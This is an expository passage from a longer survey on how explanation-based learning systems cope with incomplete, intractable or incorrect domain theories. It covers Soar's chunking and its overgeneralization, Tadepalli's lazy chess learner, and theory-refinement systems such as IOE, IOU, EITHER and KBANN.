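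More examples can help the program choose between explanations. Suppose a liberal senator and a conservative senator, both from states with large defence industries, vote yes. The theory can explain the conservative's vote by his politics or by his state's defence industry, but it can explain the liberal's vote only by the industry. Then a conservative from a state with no defence industry votes no. This counts against the rule that conservatives vote yes, while the rule about defence industries still explains both yes votes.

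William Cohen's version of EBL uses abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it. Roughly, the program gathers the possible explanations of its positive examples, uses negative examples to eliminate some of the resulting rules, and looks for a small set of the remaining rules that covers the positive examples. This gives up one of EBL's main attractions, learning from a single example. The program also can't find the real reason for a vote if the theory doesn't include it. If both yes votes were really favours to a party leader, and the theory has no rules about favours, the program will still attribute them to the defence industry.

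### Theories simplified on purpose

Researchers sometimes make a theory false deliberately because the true one is too slow to use. The rules of chess, for example, are a complete and correct theory of the game, but fully explaining why a move is good would require searching every possible continuation, which no program of the time could do.

According to Ellman, an intractable theory behaves like an incomplete one if the program abandons any proof that takes too long, and becomes an incorrect one if the program uses approximations to finish sooner. A designer therefore has to choose between a program that learns less and one that risks learning false rules. Ellman's examples of approximations include treating random events as independent or equally likely, ignoring some of the ways physical devices can affect each other, and assuming an opponent won't try to interfere.

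A chess program has far fewer move sequences to examine if it ignores its opponent's moves. If each side has about 30 legal moves at every turn, three moves by each player can unfold in about $30^6$ ways, or 729 million. A program that considers only its own three moves examines about $30^3$ sequences, or 27,000.

*Lazy Explanation-Based Learning* (Tadepalli, 1989) offered a solution to the intractable theory problem, using a program that learned to play chess endgames. Ellman describes an earlier version of the approach, in which the program assumes that the opponent has no counterplan and uses this simple theory until something goes wrong. It then analyses the failure and revises or withdraws the assumption that caused it. The method is lazy because the program puts off checking an explanation until it has a reason to.

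An invented endgame shows how this produces an overgeneral plan. White has a king and a pawn, and Black has only a king. The pawn is three moves from the square on the far edge of the board where it will become a queen, and White's king is too far away to help. In the training example, Black's king is seven moves from that square. White advances the pawn three times and goes on to win.

If the program ignores Black's moves, its explanation needs only the pawn and the three empty squares in front of it. The program learns that White, on its turn, can win by advancing any pawn with three clear squares left to cross. In the next game, Black's king starts three moves from the promotion square. The king approaches as the pawn advances, then captures the new queen immediately, and the game is a draw.

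The training example included the position of Black's king, but the program discarded it because the explanation hadn't used it, just as the stacking program discarded the flat top. But this program has the full rules of chess, so it can work out why the plan failed and add the missing condition that Black's king must start more than three moves from that square.

It is less clear how well this worked in practice. Sebastian Thrun, who later built a chess-learning program called NeuroChess, grouped Tadepalli's work with several neural-network programs that also learned from the final outcome of games. Unlike them, Tadepalli's program analysed its games using knowledge of chess. Thrun wrote that all of these programs reportedly still played below the level of GNU-Chess, a publicly available program that researchers used as a benchmark. We can't tell from that comparison how much of the weakness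 came from ignoring the opponent.

Planning for robots and factories raises the same difficulty, even though there is no opponent. Any action might change many facts about the world, and checking every possible effect takes time. In *Simplifications in Temporal Persistence*, Chien (1987) dealt with this by simplifying how a program reasons about what stays the same. Ellman summarizes the simplification as assuming that state variables persist, meaning that a fact that was true before an action is still true afterwards.

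Suppose a robot weighs an empty crate and gets 4, fills it with books, and then puts it on a fragile end table that weighs 5. Its theory may include a correct rule that adding books makes a crate heavier. But if the robot makes this same assumption and treats the weight as unchanged, it never uses that rule, and it learns a plan that breaks the table.

*Using and Refining Simplifications* (Chien, 1989) describes how a planner can recover from such mistakes. The planner builds a first plan using limited inference, carries it out and monitors whether it achieves the goal. If the plan unexpectedly fails, the planner explains the failure and uses the explanation to refine the plan. It does the same if a plan unexpectedly succeeds, since this also shows that its reasoning missed something. The planner can use the failure to decide where to look, so it doesn't have to check every possible effect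 of every action. Chien reports that, in theory, this approach converges on a sound plan.

Convergence is a much stronger result than a false theory normally allows. *An explanation-based learning approach to incremental planning*, a thesis on the same approach, points out that exhaustive reasoning can require too much computation even for a system whose theory is complete and correct. When such a planner makes a mistake, its theory already contains the knowledge needed to explain it. The owner of the hair dryer, however, had no rule connecting the light switch to the outlet, so further reasoning from the same knowledge could not have revealed the cause.

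Convergence also doesn't make the early plans safe. The planner keeps using an overgeneral plan until it produces an unexpected result, which could take a long time if the situations that expose the error are rare. In a practice game of chess, the delay results in a few draws, but a robot that learns the same way has to break something, or at least fail at its task, before it improves.

*Applying Abstraction and Simplification to Learn in Intractable Domains* describes a program that learns usable, correct rules covering only part of the domain, rather than usable but incorrect ones. It starts with small problems and uses the results to simplify learning from larger ones. In the invented endgame, the program could begin with pawns that are one move from becoming a queen and work out every reply Black could make. It could then use those results to handle pawns that are two moves away, and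 then three. Until it got that far, it would have no rule for the pawn that White would already have pushed under Tadepalli's method.

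## How can a learner overgeneralize from its own sound reasoning?

A program can learn a bad rule even if everything in its domain theory is true. This happens when the program reaches the right answer but its record of how it got there is incomplete. The learned rule then lacks a condition that the original reasoning took into account.

Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, is a well-documented case of this kind of overgeneralization. It is a cognitive architecture, a general framework for building agents for particular tasks. Its learning method, chunking, turns a stretch of an agent's own reasoning into a single new rule. *Mapping Explanation-Based Generalization onto Soar* (Rosenbloom and Laird, 1986) describes chunking as similar to explanation-based generalization (EBG), but independently developed and not identical. EBG starts from a proof, while chunking starts from a record of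 the rules that fired as the agent worked on a problem. The agent also has to choose what to try next, and these choices can affect its answer without becoming part of the explanation.

### From an impasse to a new rule

*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes how a Soar agent acts by selecting operators, which are actions such as moving a block or adding two numbers. Some of the agent's rules propose operators, some express preferences among the proposed operators, and others carry out the selected one.

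Sometimes these rules don't determine what to do next. The agent may have no operator to consider, several with no way to choose between them, or a selected operator it doesn't know how to carry out. Soar responds to this situation, known as an impasse, by creating a substate, a separate workspace for solving the problem. There the agent can plan, simulate the effects of its actions or recall facts. It can also use everything in the original workspace, called the superstate.

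Anything that the reasoning in the substate adds to the superstate is a result. As soon as a result appears, Soar builds a new rule, called a chunk, by tracing backward:

1. It starts with the rule that created the result and looks at each item that this rule tested.
2. If the item belongs to the superstate, it becomes a condition of the chunk.
3. If the item exists only in the substate, Soar goes to the rule that created it and repeats the process.

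The next time those conditions hold, the chunk supplies the result immediately, and the agent doesn't reach an impasse.

Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985), in *Chunking in Soar*, called the effect implicit generalization. It happens because a feature the agent never examined can't become a condition of the learned rule, or chunk. Their agent solved a puzzle with eight sliding tiles. When it worked out that a certain move would put the empty space where it belonged, the chunk didn't mention which tile had moved, because the reasoning hadn't depended on that. EBG dropped the colour of the red box for the same reason.

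### Where to put a box

The Soar manual's chapter *Procedural Knowledge Learning* defines a correct chunk as one that produces exactly the results the original reasoning would have produced. A chunk is overgeneral if it can apply in situations where that reasoning would never have occurred. Both definitions compare the chunk with the agent's reasoning, not with the world, so a chunk that accurately reproduces reasoning from a false domain theory still counts as correct.

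An invented example shows how a chunk can fail this test. A robot has to put a box away in a room with an oak table and a glass cabinet, each with free space on top. The robot has no rule for carrying out "put the box away", so Soar opens a substate, where three rules fire.

| Rule | What it checks about the surface | Does Soar trace back through it? |
|---|---|---|
| Propose any surface with free space on top | It has free space | Yes |
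| Rate a sturdy surface as the best choice | It is sturdy | No |
| Record the selected surface as the box's destination | Nothing further | Yes |

The first rule proposes the table and the cabinet, the second favours the table, and the third records the table as the destination. The answer is right, and all three rules are sensible.

Soar then traces backward from the third rule, which created the result. That rule tested the selected operator, which came from the first rule after it had checked for free space. Soar skips the second rule because it only expressed a preference. The resulting chunk treats any surface with free space on top as a destination for a box. When the robot brings in another box, the chunk matches twice and records both the table and the cabinet, although the original reasoning would never have recorded the cabinet.

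The stacking program that ignored sloping tables had no knowledge about flat tops, but this robot had knowledge that sturdiness matters and used it to choose the table.

Soar's designers deliberately left preferences out of the explanation. They thought preferences should only make the search faster, and that any test needed for a correct answer belongs in the rules that propose operators or recognize a solution. If the robot's first rule had proposed only sturdy surfaces, the chunk would have kept that condition.

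The Soar manual accepts that people sometimes have good reason to build agents differently. For example, a designer can mark an operator as "worst" so that the agent selects it only after ruling out all the others. The operator's result may be right only because the alternatives failed, but the chunk won't include their failure as a condition. Soar always traces preferences that require or prohibit an operator, however, since these determine whether the operator is allowed.

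Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell described the problem in a 1986 workshop paper, *Overgeneralization during Knowledge Compilation in Soar*, soon after chunking was introduced in Soar. The current Soar manual lists several other ways a chunk can misrepresent the reasoning behind it.

### What else the explanation can miss

An agent's reasoning may depend on something being absent. Suppose the robot inspects each surface, makes a note in the substate about any that wobble, and then selects a surface with no such note. Soar can trace why a note exists, but it has no general way to describe the conditions under which a note would not exist. It therefore leaves the check out of the chunk, which then sends boxes to wobbly tables. The 1985 version of chunking also ignored such checks. A designer can avoid the error by having the robot keep its notes in the superstate, because Soar can then copy the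 check into the chunk.

The robot might also try every surface, find that none is suitable, and conclude that the box should stay on the floor. One way for a Soar agent to recognize that it has run out of options is to wait for another impasse, which opens a second substate inside the first. A rule that responds to this inner substate hasn't tested anything in the superstate, so the resulting chunk would have no conditions, and Soar rejects it.

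But the agent still has its conclusion, and can use it to reach further results. A chunk for one of those results would omit the whole search, and might make the robot leave boxes on the floor in a room full of good tables. To prevent this, a designer can add a special test to the rule that detects the impasse. Soar then learns no chunk from that conclusion, or from later results that depend on it.

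Soar can also learn an incorrect chunk when several reasons support the same result. Suppose a room contains three heavy boxes, and each leads the robot to record in the substate that something in the room is heavy. Soar stores identical records only once, so the robot requests one trolley. The resulting chunk connects heavy boxes directly to trolley requests, so it matches once for each box and requests three trolleys. A correct chunk would need a condition meaning "at least one of these reasons holds", which Soar can't currently learn. The chunk applies in the right situation but produces too many results, so it is incorrect but not overgeneral.

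A learner can also overgeneralize from a random choice. If the robot picks at random between two sturdy tables, a chunk that always gives the same answer can't be correct, because the original reasoning could have given the other one. The manual applies the same principle to operators selected through reinforcement learning, where the agent adjusts numeric preferences as it receives rewards. Early in training, those preferences may be little better than guesses, and a chunk could make a choice based on them permanent.

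Soar's documentation is inconsistent about whether this can happen. According to the manual, Soar detects selections made by chance and doesn't store the resulting chunk. Laird likewise writes that chunking isn't used when numeric preferences determine the selection. But the reference page for the *chunk* command, which controls learning, lists selection by chance among the situations Soar currently allows.

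Finally, an agent may use a fact that it recalls from long-term memory. The Soar manual gives three reasons why chunks based on such facts are unreliable:

- The fact may change after Soar has learned the chunk.
- Soar has no access to the reasons why its memory returned that fact and not another. It may have returned the fact that the agent had used most recently, and next time that could be a different one.
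- A fact recalled directly into the substate doesn't belong to the superstate, so the chunk doesn't check it.

Some designers deliberately use this last omission. After a person tells a robot how to do a task, the robot should be able to do it without hearing the instructions again, so a chunk that required the instructions would be useless. The designer can therefore have the robot store the instructions in long-term memory and recall them in a substate, so that the chunk doesn't depend on them.

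This makes it very easy to learn overgeneral chunks. The rules that test the instructions also have to test the matching features of the situation to prevent this. For instance, if the instructions concern a red button, the rules should also test that the robot is facing one. The chunk will then keep the test for the button and drop only the reference to the instructions.

### 1,263 rules or eight

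A more common problem in earlier versions of Soar was that chunks were too narrow. According to the manual, the same arithmetic agent learned 1,263 rules of a certain kind under Soar 9.4 but only 8 under Soar 9.6, because each of the 8 covered many more cases.

One of the narrow rules is for subtracting 7 from 0 when the next two digits of the top number are 0 and 5, as in 500 − 7. Because it specifies all of these digits, it doesn't apply to 302 − 5. The corresponding general rule covers both problems because it requires only that the top digit is smaller than the bottom one, that the next top digit is less than 1, and that the one after that is at least 1.

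The difference comes from what each version recorded. Soar 9.4 kept the particular values that the agent's rules had matched, such as the 7 and the 5, with no information about which could vary. Soar 9.6 introduced explanation-based behavior summarization (EBBS), which also records the variables in the original rules and any limits on them. EBBS works out which variables in different rules must refer to the same thing, much as DeJong and Mooney's program did with its GENERAL list.

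A rule with variables needs limits on their values to be safe. If Soar replaced the digits with variables but lost the requirement that the top digit be smaller than the bottom one, the rule could borrow in columns that don't need it. The narrow rules needed such limits less because each one named specific digits.

When EBBS can't express a limit on values, it keeps the specific values from the example. Suppose one rule adds two numbers and another continues only if the total is less than 5. Soar's rule language can't put a calculation inside a condition, so the chunk is correct but applies only to the two numbers in the example.

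The 1985 version of chunking also tended to keep too many conditions. It based them on whatever the agent examined in the subgoal, including features examined only while following a dead end. Laird and his colleagues were already testing a version that traced which conditions the result had depended on. They also removed conditions that seemed to barely restrict when a rule applied, which made matching faster. They acknowledged that this slightly increased the risk of overgeneral rules, but reported that it had never caused a problem in practice.

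General rules can also be slow to use. Suppose a robot at a junction has knowledge that leads it straight to the right four-step route. A learned rule that leaves out this knowledge may have to check every four-step route, and with four directions at each step, there are $4^4$, or 256, of them. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* traces all the extra computation that learned rules require in Soar to information lost during explanation-based learning, and presents a modified method whose rules provably take no more computation to use than the reasoning they replace. Keeping more of the explanation can therefore make a rule faster as well as safer, although the extra conditions may also make it apply less often.

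### Why the safeguards are off

Laird's 2022 introduction says EBBS ensures that chunks are correct relative to the agent's reasoning and as general as possible without being overgeneral. The manual says EBBS removes the main cause of narrow rules, but warns that overgeneral ones are still possible. The manual is the better guide because it identifies specific situations in which the method fails and the settings meant to prevent those failures.

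Most of these settings are off by default or unfinished. Chunking itself has to be turned on, and a designer can then also have Soar trace the preferences that steered the agent's choices. In the box example, this would add the condition that the surface is sturdy. According to the Soar command reference, this option is off by default because it is experimental and slows the program down. The manual adds that not every agent needs it, since in many designs the preferences don't affect which answers are correct.

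Another setting, also off by default, makes Soar reject any chunk whose reasoning relied on something being absent from the substate. Ignoring these tests for absence is harmless in some designs, and some agents use them so often that rejecting every chunk involving them would stop those agents from learning anything. The setting doesn't add the missing condition to the chunk, so the designer has to choose between a rule that may be overgeneral and no rule at all.

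The command reference also lists settings for rejecting chunks that involve omitted preferences, facts recalled from memory, selection by chance or several reasons merged into one, but none of these works yet. Soar can report statistics, such as how many chunks relied on absent or recalled information, and display every rule that contributed to a particular chunk. These tools help a designer find a faulty chunk, but they don't stop the agent from using it.

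An agent may use a faulty chunk soon after learning it, because Soar adds each new rule to memory immediately. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) contrasts this with ACT-R, another long-established cognitive architecture, which must learn a rule several times before using it. Researchers who wanted Soar to learn procedures as people do had to modify it to require repetition too. Repetition would give an agent more time to encounter a situation that exposes a mistake. But it wouldn't fix a fault in the recording method, because Soar would omit the same preference every time.

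### Correcting a rule that stays in memory

A chunk can remain in use after someone corrects the knowledge that produced it. Suppose the robot recalls from long-term memory that a particular table is sturdy, and learns a chunk for putting boxes on it. One of the table's legs later cracks, and someone updates the stored fact. The chunk doesn't test that fact, and it supplies a destination immediately, so the robot reaches no impasse that would lead it to consult its memory again. A rule learned by EBG can outlast a correction in the same way. The stacking rule contains the number 5, and would still contain it if someone changed the weight of end tables in the domain theory to 3.

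Soar's design prevented it from finding a faulty rule and deleting or rewriting it. Laird described the restrictions in a talk abstract published in AIList Digest's *AIList V6 #4* (1988). Chunking, Soar's only way of learning, could add rules but never change, replace or forget them, and neither the learning mechanism nor the agent's own reasoning could inspect them. According to the abstract, Soar acquired incorrect knowledge whenever it built a chunk from an invalid inductive inference. Laird and his colleagues had proposed that chunking and Soar's general problem solving might together be enough for all cognitive learning, but he admitted that Soar's difficulty in recovering from errors made this a radical hypothesis.

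*Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar* (Laird, 1988) proposed correcting the agent's decisions while leaving its existing long-term knowledge unchanged. The agent deliberately reconsiders a decision that might be wrong. If it finds a mistake, it works out a better choice, and chunking turns that reasoning into a rule that corrects the decision in future. Laird demonstrated this for knowledge about which action to choose and described extensions to other kinds of knowledge. Neither the method nor its extensions required a change to Soar's architecture.

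A new rule can override an old one because Soar evaluates all available preferences before it selects an operator. In the box example, the old chunk would still record the glass cabinet as a destination, but a new chunk could reject the operator that carries a box there. The robot wouldn't need to identify the faulty rule.

The new rule corrects only the cases it covers. If it rules out only glass cabinets as a place for boxes, the old chunk can still lead the agent to put them on a flimsy card table. The agent also needs a reason to reconsider its decision, and the old chunk doesn't provide one, because it lets the agent act without hesitation.

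Later work used failures in the environment as that reason. Laird, Pearson and Huffman, in *Knowledge-directed Adaptation in Multi-level Agents*, describe a Soar agent at a table with a light, a red button and a green button. Only the red button controls the light. The instructor tells the agent to push the red button to turn on the light, but the agent can't explain why this would work. It guesses that pushing the button directly turns on the light, and its built-in assumptions treat an object's type as important but not its colour. It therefore learns that pushing any button on the same table as a light will turn that light on.

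The rest of the agent's reasoning follows from this guess and leads to a second rule, to push some button on the table whenever the goal is to turn on the light. An earlier version of the system would have asked the instructor to confirm the guess. The new version skips this step and relies on a program called IMPROV to correct mistakes later.

If the agent pushes the green button, the light stays off and the agent doesn't know what to do next. IMPROV treats this as a sign of an error. It tries other plans until one works, then compares that plan with the failed one. Both plans push a button, so the mistake must be in the choice of button.

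The comparison doesn't show which difference between the buttons matters. The green button is also to the right of the red one, so the agent could wrongly conclude that it should push the button on the left. If someone then swapped the buttons, it would fail again and have to repeat the recovery. An instructor can prevent this by telling the agent to think about colour.

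## How far can more examples correct a flawed theory?

In EBG, an example that the domain theory already explains can't correct the theory. The program gets the same rule if it finds the same proof as before, and stores a second rule next to the first if it finds a different one. It never checks the rule against the other examples. Later systems let examples change what the program had taken from its theory, though some systems allowed much larger changes than others.

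### What several explanations have in common

In *A Study of Explanation-Based Methods for Inductive Learning*, Flann and Dietterich (1989) worked with theories that are true but too broad. The theory defines one concept, such as "cup", while the teacher's examples all belong to a narrower one, such as "plastic cup". A program can use EBG here if it assumes that the conditions it extracts from a proof define the narrower concept.

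Flann and Dietterich pointed out that several existing programs already made a guess of this kind. LEX2, for instance, could integrate $5x^2$ by first moving the 5 outside the integral sign. EBG showed that this step would work for any constant, and LEX2 then treated it as the best first step for any constant. But for $0x^4$, multiplying out the zero first is quicker.

Their own method, induction over explanations (IOE), begins like multiple-example EBG, which explains each example and keeps the largest part that all the proofs share. IOE then looks up the value that each variable in this shared part had in each example, and adds two kinds of condition:

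- If a variable had the same value in every example, the definition requires that value.
- If two variables matched each other in every example, the definition requires them to match, even if the value they shared was different each time.

Suppose a theory counts an object as graspable if it is small and has a handle, or if it is a small cylinder made of insulating material. The first cup is all plastic and has no handle, the second has a handle, plastic sides and a metal bottom, and the third has a handle and is all china. Given only the first cup, EBG learns a definition that covers only insulated cylinders. Given the first two, multiple-example EBG learns that a cup must be graspable in one way or the other, and IOE adds that its sides must be plastic. Given the first and third, IOE adds that the sides and bottom must be the same material. With this theory, EBG could learn 2 definitions,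 multiple-example EBG 3, and IOE 58.

The main test used five chess concepts. The broadest is a check that loses material, in which one player is in check and every legal reply lets the opponent win a piece in a favorable exchange. In a king fork, the piece that gives check also makes the capture. The forking piece may be a knight or a "sliding" piece (a bishop, rook or queen). A skewer is a fork in which the captured piece stands behind the king.

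Flann and Dietterich used two theories of the rules of chess. Flann wrote one, and Russell had written the other earlier as a programming exercise. EBG learned from one random example at a time, while multiple-example EBG and IOE received 50 examples of each concept. An improved version of EBG learned the broadest concept in every trial, whichever concept the examples came from. Multiple-example EBG learned only the broadest concept correctly, while IOE learned all five with both theories. The table shows the results for Russell's theory.

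| Concept taught | What multiple-example EBG learned | Random examples IOE needed for a 99% chance of the exact definition |
|---|---|---|
| Knight fork | Costly check by a knight | 8 |
| Skewer | Costly check by a sliding piece | 9 |
| Sliding fork | Costly check by a sliding piece | 14 |
| Any king fork | Any costly check | 35 |
| Any costly check | Any costly check | 38 |

Nothing in the rules of chess requires the piece that gives check to be the one that captures, so this condition never appeared in a proof, and more examples of forks couldn't have added it. The designer could have added a special rule for pieces that had just given check, but writing that rule would practically require knowing the concept in advance.

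IOE succeeded because it also used regularities in the examples, which exposed it to coincidences. Suppose the definition should leave $k$ features open, each with $d$ equally likely values. The chance that every one of them has varied at least once in $m$ examples is

$$\left(1-\left(\frac{1}{d}\right)^{m-1}\right)^{k}$$

With ten features that have eight values each, four examples have a 98% chance of removing every coincidence. With ten yes-or-no features, four examples have only a 26% chance, and it takes 11 to reach 99%.

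Uneven data makes this worse. Only about one king fork in ten involves a knight, so there is about a 10% chance that 22 random examples will include none ($0.9^{22}\approx 0.1$). IOE defined "king fork" as "sliding fork" until it was given an example with a knight. Flann and Dietterich noted that this definition would be right about 90% of the time on examples drawn in the same way. The video-game agent that ran past the coin had relied on a similar coincidence.

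Still, IOE had far fewer coincidences to eliminate than a program without a theory, because it considered only the variables in its explanations. It could learn the knight fork from two well-chosen examples. ID3, a standard program that learns decision trees from examples alone, needed 3,327 to reach about 90% accuracy. That comparison overstates IOE's advantage, because ID3 received only the positions of three pieces in binary code, which Flann and Dietterich called a poor representation.

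Dietterich also suggested IOE as a remedy for promiscuous theories, which can explain almost anything. The program would find every explanation of each example and keep one that all the examples share. Danyluk objected that there may be too many explanations to generate or compare. She also warned that the method could delete true rules that weren't needed to explain the training examples. For example, if every lung cancer patient in the data had smoked, smoking could explain every case, and the method might delete a true rule about another cause.

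### Learning what the theory leaves out

IOE can add a condition only about something that appears in its explanations, so it couldn't discover the condition about flat tops that was missing from the stacking theory. In *Induction Over the Unexplained*, Mooney (1993) handled this kind of gap with a program called IOU, which assumes the theory is correct about the features it mentions and learns about the others from data.

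Mooney's example is a theory of drinking vessels that doesn't distinguish cups from mugs or shot glasses. The data consist of two cups, a shot glass, a mug and a can. IOU first discards the can, which the theory rejects because it has no handle and doesn't insulate. The theory uses eight of the 11 recorded features, so IOU removes those from the descriptions of the other four objects. It then passes the remaining three features (colour, volume and shape) to ID3.

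ID3 detected that only the cups had a small volume, and IOU defined a cup as a drinking vessel with a small volume. When ID3 ran alone on all five objects and all 11 features, it defined a cup as anything red, or anything white with a handle.

Mooney also showed why a partial theory should save examples. If the concept is a simple list of required yes-or-no features, and the theory leaves $u$ of the $n$ features unexplained, then the minimum numbers of examples needed with and without the theory are roughly in the ratio

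$$\frac{m_{\text{IOU}}}{m_{\text{no theory}}}\approx\frac{u}{n}$$

This calculation assumes that the theory is right about the features it covers and that the missing conditions involve only the other features.

In a test with invented cups, half of the objects were cups, a quarter were other drinking vessels and a quarter were neither. The theory classified every drinking vessel as a cup, so it was 75% accurate before any training, while ID3 started at 50%. After 30 examples, IOU's lead had shrunk to five percentage points. But in one run that Mooney picked at random, IOU had by then found the exact definition, while ID3's definition was 92% accurate but omitted handles, weight and insulation. The two programs would have scored almost the same on that test but disagreed about objects unlike those in it.

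Mooney found no suitable expert theories for real data, so he made some. He trained ID3 on a complete data set, turned the result into rules, and deleted 20% of the features from the rules for each category.

| | Soybean diseases | Hearing disorders |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 289 | 226 |
| Categories | 17 | 24 |
| Accuracy of the damaged theory | 50% | 39% |
| Gain from the theory | IOU with 100 examples matched ID3 with 200 | After 50 examples, IOU was about 100 examples ahead |

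These gains arose partly because Mooney derived the theories from data that included the test cases. When he set the test cases aside before deriving the theories, IOU still learned faster at first, but its lead was no longer statistically significant by the time it had learned from 95 soybean cases or 110 hearing cases. The new theories also wrongly excluded 5.7% of the soybean test cases and 16% of the hearing test cases. IOU couldn't recover those cases because it can only make a theory narrower.

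IOU also needs the right counterexamples. To learn that end tables must have flat tops, it would need an example of an unsafe stack on a sloping table. If every table in the data were flat, flatness would not help ID3 distinguish safe stacks from unsafe ones, and IOU would learn the same overgeneral rule as EBG.

### Repairing the rules themselves

EITHER, which Ourston and Mooney (1990) introduced in *Changing the Rules*, can make a theory broader as well as narrower. Mooney and Ourston (1994), in *A Multistrategy Approach to Theory Refinement*, describe its three kinds of reasoning:

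- Deduction finds the proofs behind each wrong conclusion, which shows which rules might be too permissive.
- Abduction handles examples that the theory wrongly rejects. It finds the assumptions that would complete a proof, which shows which conditions might be too strict.
- Induction learns new rules or conditions from the data when simply deleting something would spoil other answers.

EITHER is designed to preserve as much of the original theory as it can. It guarantees that the revised theory will agree with all the training examples, but not that it will agree with any others.

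Ourston and Mooney tested EITHER on recognizing promoters, the stretches of DNA just before a gene where a protein attaches to begin copying the gene. This task became a common test for such systems. The domain theory requires a promoter to have particular patterns at two contact sites and a suitable shape. EITHER got significantly better results than a purely inductive program on a data set of 53 promoters and 53 other sequences.

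Taken literally, the theory is useless, because it rejects all 53 promoters and is therefore only 50% accurate. Its main fault is that its rules require every condition to be met at once. But it contains good information about where to look in a sequence. If a sequence has to meet only some of the conditions in each rule, accuracy averages 76.5% across all the ways of relaxing the rules, and the best versions reach 97.2%.

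A neural network can correct this fault gradually. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, describe a system called KBANN that turns a theory into a network and then trains it. Each conclusion in the theory becomes a unit, and each condition becomes a connection to that unit. The unit adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts a threshold called its bias, and produces an output between 0 and 1:

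$$\text{output}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{input}-\text{bias})}}$$

Suppose a rule with four conditions is encoded as a neural network unit, and each condition's connection has a weight of 4. With a bias of 14, the unit's output is about 0.88 if all four conditions hold and 0.12 if only three do, so it behaves like the original rule. If training lowers the bias to 10, any three conditions are enough to activate the unit. Training can also make one condition count for more than another.

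KBANN initially sets the weights so that the network gives the same answers as the rules. It also adds connections with weights near zero, including some from features the theory doesn't mention, so that training can use them. It then trains the network on examples by backpropagation, the standard way to adjust weights to reduce errors.

Vidal reports in *Combining Inductive and Analytical Learning* that KBANN misclassified 4 of the 106 sequences on the promoter task, while an ordinary network trained by backpropagation without the theory misclassified 8. A difference of four sequences is small, but Towell and Shavlik also tested KBANN on a second problem in molecular biology. They report that it generalized better than purely empirical methods and better than EITHER, and that it benefited even from theories with a lot of false information.

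| Learner on the promoter task | Uses the theory? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The theory taken literally | Yes | 53 errors in 106 |
| Ordinary network | No | 8 errors in 106 |
| KBANN | Yes | 4 errors in 106 |
| EITHER | Yes | Better than a purely inductive program, but worse than KBANN |

KBANN's advantage over EITHER on this task probably came from its ability to relax a rule without deleting any particular condition. Baffes and Mooney (1993), in *Symbolic Revision of Theories with M-of-N Rules*, gave a similar ability to EITHER's successor, NEITHER, which can refine rules that require at least $M$ of $N$ conditions. NEITHER also runs more than ten times as fast as EITHER, because it builds repairs step by step instead of searching for them exhaustively.

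KBANN's trained networks are harder to read than a list of rules, so Towell and Shavlik extracted rules from them in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*. These rules were nearly as accurate as the networks and better than those from a system that refined the symbolic rules directly.

### Which rule is to blame?

A repair can fit all the data without fixing the rule that was wrong, because a false conclusion doesn't show which rules in its proof are false. The proof in the stacking example uses four rules, so $2^4-1$, or 15, different combinations of rules could be false. There would be more possibilities if the facts about the example could also be wrong.

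Suppose a crate with a volume of 8 and a density of 0.5 breaks a fragile end table. The theory gives a weight of 4 for the crate and 5 for the table, so it wrongly predicts that the stack is safe. The table may weigh less than 5. The crate may be denser at one end, so that multiplying its volume by the measured density gives the wrong weight. Or both weights may be right, and the definition of a safe stack should have mentioned flat tops. A program could remove the error by changing any of these rules, but each change would lead to different predictions about other stacks.

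Breaking more tables with similar crates wouldn't help, because each accident would involve the same rules. Weighing the table would help, because it tests one rule without the others. If the table weighs 3, the rule about end tables is false. If it weighs 5, the program can weigh the crate next, and if that weight also matches the prediction, the definition is probably wrong.

Rajamoney and DeJong proposed to automate this kind of testing. Their system would compare its predictions with what happened, list possible reasons for any contradiction, and design experiments to test each step of the explanations involved. After finding the faulty step, it would propose corrections and run further experiments to choose between them. Each experiment would measure a quantity, decide between two hypotheses, or show which quantities depend on each other.

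Danyluk illustrates Rajamoney's later system, ADEPT, with a wine bottle that shatters in a freezer. One hypothesis is that the cold shrank the glass around its contents, and another is that the liquid expanded. The program could put a glass container of water in the freezer. If the container survives, the program can reject the first hypothesis. If it breaks, as it probably will, both hypotheses remain. A bottle packed with dry sand would be a better test, because only the first hypothesis predicts that it will break.

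The value of an experiment therefore depends on whether the hypotheses predict different results. A program needs knowledge to find experiments that distinguish between them, and Danyluk objected that this knowledge could be incomplete too. She also doubted that ADEPT limited the number of hypotheses enough to make testing them all practical.

A system can also avoid assigning blame. Silver's LP, an equation-solving program that Danyluk describes, leaves its theory unchanged and keeps a score for each solution method it has learned. The score goes up when the method solves a certain type of equation and down when it fails, so LP eventually stops using bad methods. This is simple and works well if the theory is mostly right, but any faulty rule stays in the theory, where it can produce more bad methods.

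### Explanations as conjectures

Some systems used an explanation to suggest a rule the theory lacked. Dietterich describes ODYSSEUS, a program that learned by following a doctor's questions to a patient. While trying to diagnose meningitis, the doctor asked about visual problems, and ODYSSEUS couldn't explain why. It could complete an explanation if photophobia, an abnormal sensitivity to light, were evidence of acute meningitis. It therefore proposed this as a new rule, which it could check against records of earlier cases or with the doctor.

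A conjecture like this can easily be wrong. Pazzani's program OCCAM, which Danyluk also describes, guessed at causes from general principles, such as the principle that an action on an object may cause a later change in it. If one balloon wouldn't inflate, and another inflated after someone had stretched it, OCCAM would propose that stretching makes balloons easier to inflate. But if someone had dipped the second balloon in water, OCCAM would have attributed the difference to the water. It treated such rules as tentative and tested them on later examples.

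Rosenbloom and Aasman, in *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)*, applied this idea to the whole domain theory. The theory can contain statements that the program doesn't yet believe, and examples determine which explanations it accepts. In one case they describe, a program believes that dolphins are fish, and someone tells it that Fred, a dolphin, is warm-blooded. It can explain this if dolphins are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded. The observation gives the program a reason to take this explanation more seriously, even though it had rejected part of it.

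Unlike in EBG, an example can therefore lead the program to accept something new. But one observation may support several explanations. Fred's warm blood would also make sense if dolphins were an unusual kind of warm-blooded fish. Rosenbloom and Aasman recognized that their approach needs a theory that generates only plausible explanations, but both of these explanations could easily be plausible under such a theory.

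In later work on tasks such as telling similar handwritten Chinese characters apart, DeJong also treated explanations as conjectures. An explanation suggested which features of the characters might matter, and the training data had to confirm that they did.

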